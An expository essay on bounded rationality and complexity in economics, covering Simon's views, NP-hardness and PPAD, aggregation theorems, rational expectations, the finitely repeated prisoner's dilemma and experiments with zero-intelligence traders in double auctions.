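By 1978 Simon could draw on computational complexity theory, a new branch of mathematics that studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. A method that takes *n*³ steps on a problem of size *n* needs a million steps at size 100, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. Theorists call a problem tractable when the work grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, and they call the class of yes-or-no problems with this property P. The class NP, which includes P, contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution that quickly. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Any problem at least as hard as these, whether or not it is in NP, is called NP-hard.

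Simon reported the conjecture that NP-complete problems are not in P and are "probably exponentially complex". He therefore thought that "complexity is deep in the nature of things" and that neither larger computers nor cleverer people would remove the need for approximation. He warned in a footnote that most of the theorems concern the worst case, so an NP-complete problem can still be easy in most of the examples that people meet.

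Simon hoped that satisficing would make hard problems easier, and sometimes it does. In 1976, the same year as his paper, Nicos Christofides found a fast method that always gives the travelling salesman a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, provided that no detour is shorter than the direct road. But satisficing is no easier than optimizing when the standard is demanding. The satisficing question "Is there a route of at most 1,000 kilometres?" is NP-complete. Anyone who could answer such questions quickly could find the length of the shortest route, in whole kilometres up to a million, by asking 20 of them and halving the range each time. Later theorists proved that even guaranteeing a route within 0.8% of the shortest is as hard as solving every problem in NP.

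So the aspiration level determines how much computation satisficing saves, and a maximiser is a satisficer with the highest attainable standard. Velupillai (2010) uses computability theory, the study of what programs can compute, to reach the related conclusion that satisficing is more general than the economists' model of choice, which Simon called "Olympian".

### Routes and chess programs since 1976

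Simon was right that nobody can check every route, but this does not mean that nobody can find the shortest one. In 1954, George Dantzig and two colleagues found the shortest tour of 49 American cities with a method that rules out enormous numbers of routes without checking them. In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp published another exact method, which takes roughly *n*² × 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities. At a billion steps a second, their method would take about 16 minutes for 30 cities, while checking every route would take 140 trillion years. For 60 cities, their method would still take over 100,000 years. By 2006, William Cook and colleagues had found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. Researchers also have a tour of 1.9 million places around the world that is at most about 0.05% longer than the shortest.

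This shows that the travelling salesman problem was a poor example of a problem whose best answer is permanently out of reach. It doesn't contradict the theory, which allows some large cases to be easy. Real deliveries are harder, because traffic changes and customers want their parcels at certain times. A shortest route on a fixed map may therefore be another exact answer to a simplified problem.

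Simon's remark on chess became outdated even faster. In 1976 he wrote that every Class A player (a good club player in the American ranking) was far better than any existing program. In February 1977 Northwestern University's program Chess 4.5 won the Minnesota Open against human opponents, some stronger than Class A. Twenty years later an IBM machine that examined about 200 million positions a second beat the human champion in a match, and today no human can compete with the best programs.

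These machines did not at first succeed by the procedure Simon had found in human experts. Simon and Schaeffer described a choice between using a great deal of computation on a few variations and a little on each of many. The IBM machine relied heavily on examining many variations. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, beat a leading program while examining about a thousandth as many positions. A neural network guided its search toward promising moves, which is closer to the pattern recognition Simon described, though AlphaZero still examined tens of thousands of positions a second.

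Chess play has improved, but the theory of the game is still not trivial, because nobody knows whether perfect play from the opening position leads to a win or a draw. Computers have worked out perfect play for all positions with seven pieces or fewer, so substantive rationality is possible in those positions. In 2007, Simon's co-author Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts, a smaller game with about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, is a draw with perfect play.

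### Equilibria that no computer can find quickly

When several agents choose at once, economists usually predict a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an example. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and options has an equilibrium if players may choose at random with fixed probabilities. His proof does not provide a fast way to find one.

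In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that there may be no fast way to find an equilibrium. They measured the problem's difficulty with a class called PPAD rather than with NP-completeness, which concerns yes-or-no questions, because the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. The standard PPAD problem concerns a network of points joined by arrows, in which each point has at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out. The network therefore consists of separate chains and loops. Given the start of one chain, the task is to find the end of a chain or the start of another. Such a point must exist, because a finite chain with a start also has an end. But the network may have 2¹⁰⁰ points, and a small program gives only the neighbours of whichever point one asks about,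 so following the arrows could take longer than the age of the universe.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium to a high degree of precision is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon showed that this holds even with two players. Nobody has a fast method for these problems, and most theorists doubt that one exists. Other researchers proved similar results for finding the prices at which supply equals demand in some kinds of market.

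The difficulty of computing equilibria casts doubt on the idea, often attributed to Hayek, that a market works out what no planner could calculate. The computer scientist Kamal Jain summed up the objection by saying that if your laptop cannot find an equilibrium, neither can the market. Traders follow some procedure, and a computer could in principle imitate it. If the procedure always led quickly to equilibrium, the imitation would be a fast method for a PPAD-complete problem. Having many traders doesn't remove the difficulty, because a million of them working at once could at best divide the running time by a million, which offsets only about 20 doublings of that time.

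The argument applies to the hardest cases, and real markets may not be among them. When goods are substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one increases demand for all the others, fast methods can find market-clearing prices, and simple price adjustment can reach them. Two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss are also easy to solve. Markets can also clear only roughly, which was the modest standard Simon had in mind. But an economist who assumes that an economy is in exact equilibrium needs a reason to think it is one of the easy cases, and Nash's proof does not provide one.

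### The refutation of 2026

Many results in complexity theory rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption stronger than "P is not equal to NP" that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi put forward in 1999. It concerns the NP-complete problem 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The hypothesis is that the computation required to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with *n*.

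In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the proof came with a computer-checked version and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, where 2^o(n) means growth slower than any exponential. An internal Claude model found the central algorithm without human help.

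Any result that assumed the hypothesis has lost that support. One such result is from 2015, when Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein showed that if the hypothesis held, there was a limit on how fast anyone could find an approximate equilibrium that gives the players nearly the highest possible total payoff. The limit may still exist, but their argument no longer establishes it.

A method can take less than exponential time and still be impractical. One that took 2 to the power √*n* steps would have been enough to refute the hypothesis, yet with 10,000 variables it would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. Whether P equals NP remains open. The travelling salesman's problem is still NP-hard and finding a Nash equilibrium is still PPAD-complete, because those theorems compare problems with one another and do not depend on the hypothesis. The refutation does disprove part of the conjecture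 Simon reported in 1978, since it shows that at least one NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, does not take exponential time.

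## When rational individuals form an irrational system, 1973 to 1996

Gary Becker showed in 1962 that consumers who choose at random can produce an orderly demand curve. In the early 1970s mathematical economists proved that a demand curve can be disorderly even when every consumer chooses with perfect consistency.

Suppose a baker owns 12 loaves and a winemaker owns 12 bottles. The baker wants exactly two loaves with every bottle, and the winemaker wants exactly two bottles with every loaf. Wine costs 1 a bottle throughout. If bread also costs 1 a loaf, each person has goods worth 12 and a set of three items costs 3, so each person wants four sets. Together they want 12 loaves and 12 bottles, which is what they have.

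If bread costs 2, the baker's loaves are worth 24 and the baker's set costs 5, so the baker wants 4.8 sets, which contain 9.6 loaves. The winemaker still has 12 to spend and the winemaker's set costs 4, so the winemaker wants three sets, which contain three loaves. Together they want 12.6 loaves, but only 12 exist. A shortage normally pushes the price up, here moving it further from the price that clears the market. If bread costs ½, they want only 10.8 loaves, and the surplus pushes the price further down. Becker's consumers had a fixed amount to spend, but more expensive bread makes this baker richer, and the baker spends much of the gain on bread.

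As a pair, they also fail the test of consistency. When bread costs 2, they choose 12.6 loaves and 10.8 bottles, although 12 of each would cost the same. When bread costs 1, they choose 12 of each, although 12.6 loaves and 10.8 bottles would cost 0.6 less. A single person who chose this way would have no stable preference between the two bundles, yet the baker and the winemaker are each consistent.

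### What carries over from the individual to the whole

In 1973 and 1974 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved how little individual rationality guarantees about a market. Their results concern excess demand, which is the amount people want of each good minus the amount they own. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, sets out Debreu's version for an economy in which people only exchange goods. Every consumer has textbook preferences and owns some of each good. Total excess demand then has three properties:

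- It changes without jumps as prices change.
- Its total value is zero, because people spend exactly what their goods are worth.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu showed that individual rationality implies nothing beyond these properties. For any pattern of excess demand that has them, and any minimum price, however small, one can invent a population of textbook consumers that produces the pattern at all prices above that minimum. The population needs only as many consumers as there are goods. The pattern may have dozens of prices that clear the market, and price changes may lead away from all of them. The economist Yves Balasko objected that the theorem ignores prices near zero, where far fewer patterns are possible, but Kirman thinks this makes little difference.

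The theorem is compatible with efficient equilibria. The baker and the winemaker reach a Pareto optimal outcome when bread costs 1, and every equilibrium in Debreu's economy is also Pareto optimal. But consumers' rationality does not guarantee that the group will choose consistently, or that price changes will bring the economy to an equilibrium. The theorem shows that rationality doesn't prevent real populations from behaving as badly as the invented ones, though it doesn't show that they do behave that way.

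### The economy as one person

Many macroeconomists avoided this difficulty by treating all the consumers in an economy as one "representative" person who maximises utility. Kirman argued that nothing justifies this. He wrote that "individual maximization does not engender collective rationality", and added that orderly behaviour in a group is not evidence that its members are rational.

Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that the problem remains when people are nearly alike. Even if everyone has the same preferences and incomes are as close to equal as one likes without being exactly equal, total excess demand can still follow almost any pattern.

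Even when a representative person exists whose choices match the totals, economists who rely on that person's preferences can draw the wrong conclusions about welfare. Michael Jerison constructed an example in 1984 with two consumers and two combinations of prices and incomes. The representative prefers the first combination, while both real consumers prefer the second. An adviser who judged a tax reform by the representative's preferences could recommend a change that makes everybody worse off.

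Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that one agent can share the structure of a population's preferences only if individual utility is linear in what people receive, so that the hundredth loaf is worth as much as the first. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, built a model economy of households that differ from one another and cannot fully insure themselves or choose their working hours freely. A single household could reproduce the model's totals only if its tastes kept shifting or broke the usual rule that each extra unit is worth less than the last, and none of the model's households has such tastes.

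Differences between people can also make the system more orderly. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that if each higher income class contains fewer people than the one below, demand falls as prices rise, and equilibrium is unique and stable. Actual incomes don't quite follow that pattern, but he later gave a broader argument based on data. In 1991 Jean-Michel Grandmont found a similar result for an economy where tastes vary widely. His consumers need only stay within their budgets, as Becker's did, so the order comes from their variety rather than their rationality.

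### Two firms guessing each other's output

All these consumers take prices as given and ignore one another. In 1838, the French mathematician Augustin Cournot had considered a harder case, a market with only two sellers. Suppose two firms bottle spring water that costs them nothing, and the price of a bottle in cents is 120 minus the total number they sell. A firm that expects its rival to sell *q* bottles earns the most by selling half of 120 − *q*.

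Cournot assumed that each firm treats its rival's current output as fixed. If firm A sells 60, firm B responds by selling 30. A then sells 45, B sells 37.5, and both outputs approach 40. When each sells 40, neither firm can gain by changing only its own output. The price is then 40 and each firm earns 1,600.

A cleverer firm would allow for its rival's reaction. If A could commit to selling 60 and B responded with 30, the price would be 30 and A would earn 1,800. But if B reasons the same way and both sell 60, the price falls to zero and both earn nothing. A firm that foresees this has to ask what its rival foresees, and so on. Simon called the problem "the permanent and ineradicable scandal of economic theory". In his view, Cournot and his successors had each solved it by assuming a particular procedure, such as looking a fixed number of steps ahead, and so had already abandoned substantive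 rationality.

Simon's later claim that rationality is "effectively undefinable" when competitors have unlimited power to outguess each other is too strong for Cournot's own example. If the two firms choose at the same moment, and each knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows it, and so on, the regress ends. No rational firm sells more than 60, whatever it expects its rival to sell. Knowing this, neither firm has reason to sell less than 30. It follows that neither sells more than 45, then that neither sells less than 37.5, and the range keeps narrowing toward 40.

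With three firms, however, the same reasoning stops after its first step. Each firm knows that the other two might sell anything from 0 to 120 bottles between them, so any output from 0 to 60 could be its best choice, depending on what it expects them to sell. This market fits much better with Simon's claim that real markets work tolerably well because people cannot carry the guessing very far.

### Forecasts that come true

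In 1961 John Muth, one of Simon's co-authors on the factory production rule, proposed that economists assume people's forecasts agree on average with the predictions of the economic theory itself. This assumption became known as the rational expectations hypothesis.

For example, suppose farmers plant in spring, and the total harvest in tonnes equals the price they expect. In autumn, the price is 120 minus twice the harvest. If farmers expect a price of 40, they harvest 40 tonnes and the price is 40. This is the only forecast that comes true when everyone acts on it. Bad weather or a bumper crop will push the price above or below 40 in any one year, but the forecast errors average zero if these shocks do.

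The table shows the price in the first three years, without such shocks, if the price in the year before was 45.

| Year | Farmers expect last year's price | Farmers expect the average of all past prices | Farmers expect what the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 45 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Simon objected that nobody could follow the procedure in the last column. Farmers would have to share a model of the market and be able to solve it, and he thought that real businesses, investors and consumers have only a tiny fraction of the necessary knowledge and computing power. He also found almost no evidence for the hypothesis and doubted that it deserved the name "rational". A forecast that is right on average can still be far off every year, and planning on the average is best only when costs are like those in the factory rule.

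Robert Lucas, the Chicago economist who did most to bring Muth's idea into macroeconomics, answered part of this in 1986. Zeckhauser (1986), in *Comments*, quotes him as describing economics as the study of "decision rules that are steady states of some adaptive process". People try things, keep what works and eventually stop revising. Lucas conceded that economists had no useful model of how this happens, but he thought they could predict where it ends. The middle column of the table supports him. Farmers who simply average past prices reach 40 by the third year without knowing anything about supply or demand. (With other numbers it would usually take longer.)

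The same column also supports Simon, who had pointed out in 1976 that many procedures, rational or not, can produce unbiased forecasts, so accurate forecasts would not show that farmers had solved a model. The farmers who rely on last year's price never learn to expect 40, so whether the market stabilizes depends on the procedure they use. By 1996 Simon saw most supporters of rational expectations retreating to models of gradual learning. One of them, Thomas Sargent, had called his book on the subject *Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics*. Simon regretted that Sargent had borrowed his term without observing how people form expectations.

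Lucas's best evidence was the prediction that over long periods prices rise in line with the quantity of money. Zeckhauser found the evidence convincing but noted that people with limited rationality might produce the same pattern. People also need repetition to learn, and most of them plan for retirement only once, whereas a farmer sells a crop every year. Zeckhauser had discovered that many Harvard professors had not spent even an hour choosing among their pension plans, and nobody can make a profit by correcting their mistake.

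### Rationality that depends on other people

Kenneth Arrow's voting theorem had shown how hard it is to combine individual rankings. In *Rationality of Self and Others in an Economic System* (1986), he drew a more general conclusion about markets, that rationality "is not a property of the individual alone" but depends on the social setting. He repeated the argument in an essay for the Palgrave dictionary of economics.

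The assumption of rationality best suits an economy with a market for every good at every future date and in every circumstance. A farmer could sell wheat today for delivery in ten years if that summer turns out dry. With 1,000 goods, ten years and 20 possible circumstances in each year, the economy would have 200,000 prices. The farmer would have many prices to look up, but wouldn't need to forecast any or consider what everybody else was thinking.

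Most of these markets do not exist. Arrow, in *Knowledge, Belief and the Economic System*, adds that some cannot exist, such as a market for a product that nobody has invented. People therefore have to predict future prices themselves, a burden that Arrow considered "of an entirely different magnitude" from choosing at known prices. Hayek had praised the price system because a manufacturer who uses tin needs to know only that tin has become more expensive. But a manufacturer deciding whether to build a tinplate factory has to know what tin will cost for the next 20 years. That depends on how many factories rivals are planning, which depends on the rivals' own forecasts.

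People's forecasts can still be consistent with one another, but according to *Incomplete Markets* (2023), a reference entry on economies of this kind, people must know how the markets work, and the economy must be stable enough for them to learn what to expect. Market power makes forecasting harder. A monopolist in an elementary textbook needs to know only how many customers will buy at each price, but changing the price also affects other prices and incomes, which affect the number of customers. In a passage quoted by the experimental economist Vernon Smith, Arrow concluded that even a monopolist needs "a full general equilibrium model of the economy". In *Behavioral Economics Research and The Foundations of Economics* (2005), Smith treated this as an example of an assumption that economists and psychologists accept too readily, that a market can be rational only if the people in it are.

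Arrow also argued that rational people may not know which equilibrium to expect. As Zeckhauser summarises him, an economy with missing markets can have a continuum of equilibria. Even two can create this difficulty, as in the case of a bank. If all the depositors expect the others to leave their money in the bank, each does best to leave it there too. If they all expect a rush to withdraw, each does best to withdraw first, and the bank fails. The depositors are rational in both cases, so their rationality does not explain which one happens.

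Knowing that others are rational can even remove a reason to act. Suppose a speculator offers to sell shares at 100. A buyer who knows that the speculator is rational and does not need the cash should refuse, suspecting that the speculator knows something bad about the company. If all speculators were rational and knew this about one another, they would not trade on differences in information, yet such trades are common on real stock markets.

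Zeckhauser accepted much of this but thought Arrow had left out the practical question of how far people fall short of the best they could do. He knew of no hard evidence on this and guessed that people manage everyday choices much better than rare ones. He also observed that real prices behave far more sensibly than the theory requires. Arrow had suggested that limits on rationality might help explain this by reducing the number of equilibria. Zeckhauser suspected that a theorist as good as Arrow could just as easily find cases in which such limits increase the number.

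### A hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Economists could show exactly how limited rationality improves the joint result in one kind of situation. Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma 100 times, and both know when the game will end. The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects.

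In the last round nobody can punish a defector later, so two rational players both defect. They know this in round 99, so cooperating then cannot earn them any goodwill, and they defect in that round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to round 1. They end up with 100 each, when they could have had 300 each by cooperating.

The American economist Roy Radner showed in 1980 that this changes if players tolerate an average payoff slightly below their best. Suppose both players plan to cooperate until one of them defects, and to defect in every round after that. A player who defects in the last round gains 2. Defecting one round earlier also gains 2, but the other player's defection in the last round cancels the gain, and defecting any earlier loses more than it gains. The most anyone can gain by departing from the plan is therefore 2 in total, or 0.02 a round. Players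 who are content to be within 0.02 of their best possible average have no reason to depart from it.

These players satisfice even though each has the computing power to work out the better plan; they just don't bother. The result also depends on how they measure their tolerance. By the last round, a gain of 2 is large compared with the 3 at stake. If players instead allowed themselves a loss of 0.02 for each round still to come, such a plan would hold only if both defected in the last 99 rounds. That would leave one round of cooperation in a 100-round game, but 9,901 in a 10,000-round game.

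In 1985 the Israeli mathematician Abraham Neyman obtained cooperation by limiting computation instead. His players choose simple machines, called finite automata, to play for them. Each machine has a fixed number of internal states, and each state specifies a move. The opponent's move then determines whether the machine stays in that state or switches to another. A machine that cooperates until the opponent defects needs only two states.

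Defecting for the first time in round 100 is much harder for a machine, which needs 99 cooperating states and one defecting state to do it. Its opponent does the same thing in every round until then, so the machine can tell the rounds apart only by being in a different state in each. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same cycle and cooperate to the end. If neither player can use a machine with more than 99 states, neither can profit from departing from the two-state plan. These players tolerate no loss and choose the best machine available to them. Neyman also proved that larger machines, including some that can count to the last round, can come close to full cooperation if the game is long enough.

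Simon cited Radner's result as evidence that bounded rationality can produce better outcomes than unbounded rationality. But the limits make cooperation possible and don't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect throughout, both will still defect, whether they settle for nearly optimal payoffs, as in Radner's model, or are limited to strategies that a finite automaton can carry out, as in Neyman's.

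Tighter limits would do harm. A machine with a single state either always cooperates or always defects, so it cannot punish an opponent for defecting. Players restricted to such machines would both choose the one that defects and get 100 each. Limiting only one player can also do harm, since an opponent with 100 states can cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect in the last, getting 5 and leaving the simpler machine with nothing in that round.

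The two-state plan is also fragile if players make mistakes. If each of them defects by accident in 1% of rounds, they have only about a 37% chance of getting through the first 50 rounds without an accident, and a single accident ends cooperation for good. A more forgiving plan would do better, but it may need a more complicated machine. And when players have the same interests, being unable to count to 100 doesn't help them. If both would earn a bonus by switching moves together in the last round, their machines would miss it.

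Cooperation can also hurt outsiders, as it would among firms like Cournot's, which Radner studied. If the two water companies sold 30 bottles each instead of 40, the price would be 60 and each would earn 1,800 instead of 1,600. In a market that lasts 100 periods, either could gain at most 225 by breaking the agreement, or 2.25 a period, so a very small tolerance would sustain it. Customers would pay 50% more per bottle, and allocative efficiency would fall from 89% to 75%.

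## Markets of traders that do not optimise, 1993 to 2021

The theorems about demand and equilibrium leave out how buyers and sellers agree on a price. Experimenters had been studying that since 1948, when Edward Chamberlin had students meet in pairs and bargain. Prices varied widely, and the students missed many of the possible gains from trade. In 1962 Vernon Smith reported that when students instead called out their prices to the whole room, prices soon settled close to the level at which supply equals demand, although no student knew that level.

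### The double auction

Smith's students traded in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices. At any moment a buyer can make a bid or a seller can make an offer, which usually must improve on the best one so far. When a bid reaches an offer, the two traders exchange a unit at whichever price came first, and everyone starts again with new bids and offers. Many stock exchanges use a variant of this auction.

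In the laboratory, the experimenter privately tells each buyer what a unit is worth to them and each seller what a unit costs, and pays the traders according to their profit. Knowledge is scattered among the traders, as in Hayek's account of markets, but the experimenter has all of it and can calculate how well the market has done.

Suppose three buyers value a unit at 10, 8 and 4, three sellers have costs of 2, 5 and 9, and each can trade one unit. At any price between 5 and 8, two buyers and two sellers want to trade, so supply equals demand. If those four trade with one another, the total gain is 18 − 7 = 11, the largest possible.

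| Who trades | Total gain | Allocative efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 buys from 2, 8 buys from 5 | 8 + 3 = 11 | 100% |
| 4 buys from 2, 10 buys from 5 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 64% |
| 10 buys from 9, 8 buys from 5, 4 buys from 2 | 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 | 55% |

In the second row, the buyer who values a unit at 4 takes one that should have gone to the buyer at 8. The only seller left for the buyer at 8 has a cost of 9, so they don't trade. In the third row, all six people trade and nobody makes a loss, but the total gain from trade is even smaller. Economists call the buyer at 4 and the seller at 9 "extramarginal" because they would stay out of the market at any price that balances supply and demand.

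### A trading program with one line of code

After the stock market crash of 1987, newspapers and investigators blamed automated trading programs. Shyam Sunder, then at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted this and started a course on program trading. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that the students first traded with one another by keyboard, and their prices soon settled between $82 and $86, where supply equalled demand. The students then wrote programs to trade for them. Prices in the programs' trading started near $100 and reached the same range more erratically.

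The students wanted to compete against a program written by Sunder, so he and Dhananjay Gode wrote one with a one-line strategy. A seller asks for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bids a random amount between zero and its value. A market of 12 copies of the program was about as efficient as the market of students. Gode and Sunder assumed that a bug had caused this result and spent months looking for it.

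Gode and Sunder published the result in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993). A zero-intelligence trader submits random bids or offers and has no memory, so it cannot learn. The idea came partly from Gary Becker's randomly choosing consumers, whom Gode and Sunder in effect moved into Smith's auction. According to Ladley, they ran markets with 12 traders under five patterns of supply and demand, with prices in whole numbers from 1 to 200. They compared business students with two kinds of random trader, one that could trade at a loss and one that could not.

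| Traders | Prices | Allocative efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Settled quickly near equilibrium | About 99% |
| Random, barred from losses | Varied widely, then narrowed towards equilibrium within each period | About 99% |
| Random, with no restriction | Showed no tendency to settle | At most about 90% |

A figure of 90% for traders that will buy at any price depends more on the buyers and sellers the experimenter chose than on the traders' behaviour or the auction. In the small market above, unrestricted random traders with enough time will exchange all three units. The total gain is then 22 − 16 = 6, or 55% of the maximum, regardless of who trades with whom. If the third seller's cost were 14 instead of 9, the gain would be 1, or 9%.

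Traders barred from losses can also do as badly as 55% in that market, but they often do better because only buyers who value a unit highly can bid high for it. Gode and Sunder concluded that a market can produce aggregate rationality "not only from individual rationality but also from individual irrationality".

Ladley reports that Gode and Sunder also looked at how traders divided the gains. They compared each trader's profit with what it would have been at the equilibrium price. Over successive trading days the students' profits moved slightly closer to those amounts, while the random traders' profits did not. Learning may therefore affect how traders divide the gains even when it adds almost nothing to the total.

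### What the auction's rules contribute

In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?* (1997), Gode and Sunder tried to explain these results by the auction's rules. A market can lose gains in three ways: traders make deals at a loss, they fail to agree on deals that would benefit both sides, or extramarginal traders displace others whose deals would produce larger gains. If traders have the judgement to refuse losses, the first problem disappears. Sunder gives figures for how well random traders who refuse losses do on average in the worst case, and simple versions of the auction show where these figures come from.

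A seller has a cost of 0 and a buyer values the unit at 1. Each names one random price between 0 and 1. Half of the time the seller asks for more than the buyer bids and they don't trade, so the average gain is 50% of what it could be. If they can keep trying, they will eventually agree.

Suppose there is also a large crowd of other buyers who value the unit at only *v*, which is less than the best buyer's value of 1. If someone hands out the unit at random, it almost certainly goes to one of the crowd, and if *v* is close to 0 nearly all the gain is lost. Suppose instead that the buyers submit binding sealed bids and the highest bid wins. Each buyer bids at random between zero and their own value, so the highest bid from the crowd will be almost exactly *v*. The best buyer beats it with probability 1 − *v*. Otherwise, the unit goes to someone who values it at *v*. The average gain is (1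 − *v*) + *v*², which is lowest when *v* is ½, at 75% of the maximum. If *v* is higher, the crowd wins more often but less is lost when it does.

In a double auction the seller names prices too. Suppose everyone quotes a price before the auctioneer matches the best bid with the best offer, and unaccepted quotes stay open until someone improves on them. Once the best buyer has bid more than *v*, which happens with probability 1 − *v* in each round, the crowd can no longer compete. The crowd gets the unit only if, before then, there is a round in which the best buyer's bid and the seller's offer are both below *v*. That has probability *v*² in each round, so the crowd's chance of winning is *v*²/(*v*² + 1 − *v*). In the worst case, *v* is about 0.64 and the crowd wins 53% of the time. Each such win loses 0.36 of the possible gains from trade, so the average loss is 19%, which leaves 81%.

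These figures are averages, so a single auction can turn out worse. They also depend on nobody being able to resell a unit, since a buyer from the crowd could otherwise sell it to the best buyer. The 81% figure applies to an auction that collects quotes before matching them. The 1993 experiment matched quotes as they arrived, which Sunder says is less efficient. So the rules alone do not guarantee the 99% that Gode and Sunder observed, which also depended on the values and costs in their five markets.

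### Who prevents the losses?

Gode and Sunder called the ban on losses a budget constraint and treated it as discipline that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat (2021), in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that no market could impose it. An exchange can stop a buyer with $100 from bidding $120, because the buyer could not pay. It has no reason to stop the same buyer from paying $100 for something worth only $60 to them, and no way of knowing what the item is worth to them. To enforce the rule, the organisers would have to interrogate buyers about their values, search them for extra cash and confiscate it.

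The rule therefore describes the traders, who refuse any deal that would leave them worse off. This is individual rationality in the narrow sense that game theorists use. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that, in the same auction, random traders with this rule reached nearly full efficiency and those without it did not. They conclude that the efficiency comes from the traders' behaviour and not just from the structure of the market.

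They are right about the rule. Tubaro (2009) had reached a similar view in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, based on an earlier version of their paper. She cites a 1987 auction experiment in which the researchers expected some people to bid more than the item was worth to them. They gave each bidder a starting balance, deducted losses from it, and excluded anyone whose balance reached zero. This is a real budget constraint, but it does not stop people from making bad deals until their money is gone. Sunder also comes close to conceding the point in a later account, which describes traders as having "the judgment to avoid losses".

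But individual rationality is not sufficient for a Pareto optimal result, although Gjerstad and Shachat write that it is both necessary and sufficient. The buyer and seller who have only one try obey the rule and still fail to trade half of the time. Gjerstad and Shachat cite a 1975 theorem by Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter, in which people who propose random trades, but never one that would make them worse off, eventually reach a Pareto optimum. In that process people can trade again with what they have bought, which Gode and Sunder's traders cannot do.

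The auction also has to give traders enough chances to quote new prices. In Gode and Sunder's market, each sale cancels all the open bids and offers, so traders draw new random prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this feature and finds that avoiding losses is no longer enough for efficiency. Without the new draws, the double auction did better than other ways of trading one unit after another. Learning also helped a great deal, whereas it slightly reduced efficiency when traders drew new prices after every sale.

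Tubaro places the random traders somewhere between mindlessness and maximisation, because they improve their position without trying to improve it as much as possible. She also points to a second, less obvious restriction, that a trader with several units had to buy the most valuable one first or sell the cheapest one first. She compares this with an example from the nineteenth-century French engineer Jules Dupuit, in which a household buys water for drinking and washing before water for a garden fountain. Random traders who bought the fountain water first would seem less rational. But this restriction probably matters less than the ban on losses, since Gode and Sunder report similar results when each trader had only one unit.

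The main finding of 1993 still holds. The students could remember past prices, guess what others would do and hold out for a better deal, but in those five markets these abilities added almost nothing to the efficiency that random traders achieved by avoiding losses. The experiment suggests that the auction replaced most, but not all, of the traders' intelligence.

### Do prices converge?

Gode and Sunder also wrote that the random traders' prices converged to equilibrium. Gjerstad and Shachat measured how much prices varied within a trading period. The median standard deviation was 8.53 for random traders barred from losses, 1.70 for people who had already traded for several periods, and 1.74 for programs that learned from past bids and offers. These programs were simple learners, but they did optimise, because they estimated how likely the other side was to accept each price and chose the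 one with the highest expected profit.

The random traders' prices narrow during each period even though nobody learns anything. In the market with three buyers and three sellers, the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2 are the most likely to trade first, at any price from 2 to 10. If the buyer at 8 and the seller at 5 trade next, their price has to be between 5 and 8. The last price is therefore close to equilibrium, but early prices in the next period vary widely again. Gjerstad and Shachat imagine a grain exchange where a contract sells for $624 at 9:35, $371 ten minutes later and then $736, and ends the day at $514, close to equilibrium. Few people would say that the price had converged, especially if the same thing happened every day.

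Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, tested whether people also depend on this narrowing. Whenever a trader used up a value or a cost, the computer immediately gave the same one to somebody else, so supply and demand never shrank. In the first market, supply equalled demand at prices between 55 and 60. Over nearly 800 trades by 16 participants, the standard deviation of prices fell from about 9 in the first hundred trades to about 2.5 in the last hundred. The average price in the last hundred was 63. In a simulation of random traders under the same conditions, the standard deviation stayed at about 26 and the average price was 78. So people do something in the market that random traders don't, though this experiment doesn't identify what.

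The computer scientist Dave Cliff looked for the smallest addition that would make simulated prices behave like human ones. According to Ladley, Cliff and Janet Bruten (1997) repeated Gode and Sunder's simulations and found that random traders imitate people well only when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical. Suppose ten sellers each have a unit that costs them 50, and five buyers each value a unit at 100. Competition between the sellers should push the price down to 50. Random traders who avoid losses will keep trading at prices between 50 and 100, because no seller notices that others are cheaper. The market is still 100% efficient, since every possible trade produces the same total gain of 50, but the sellers keep profits that competition should have removed.

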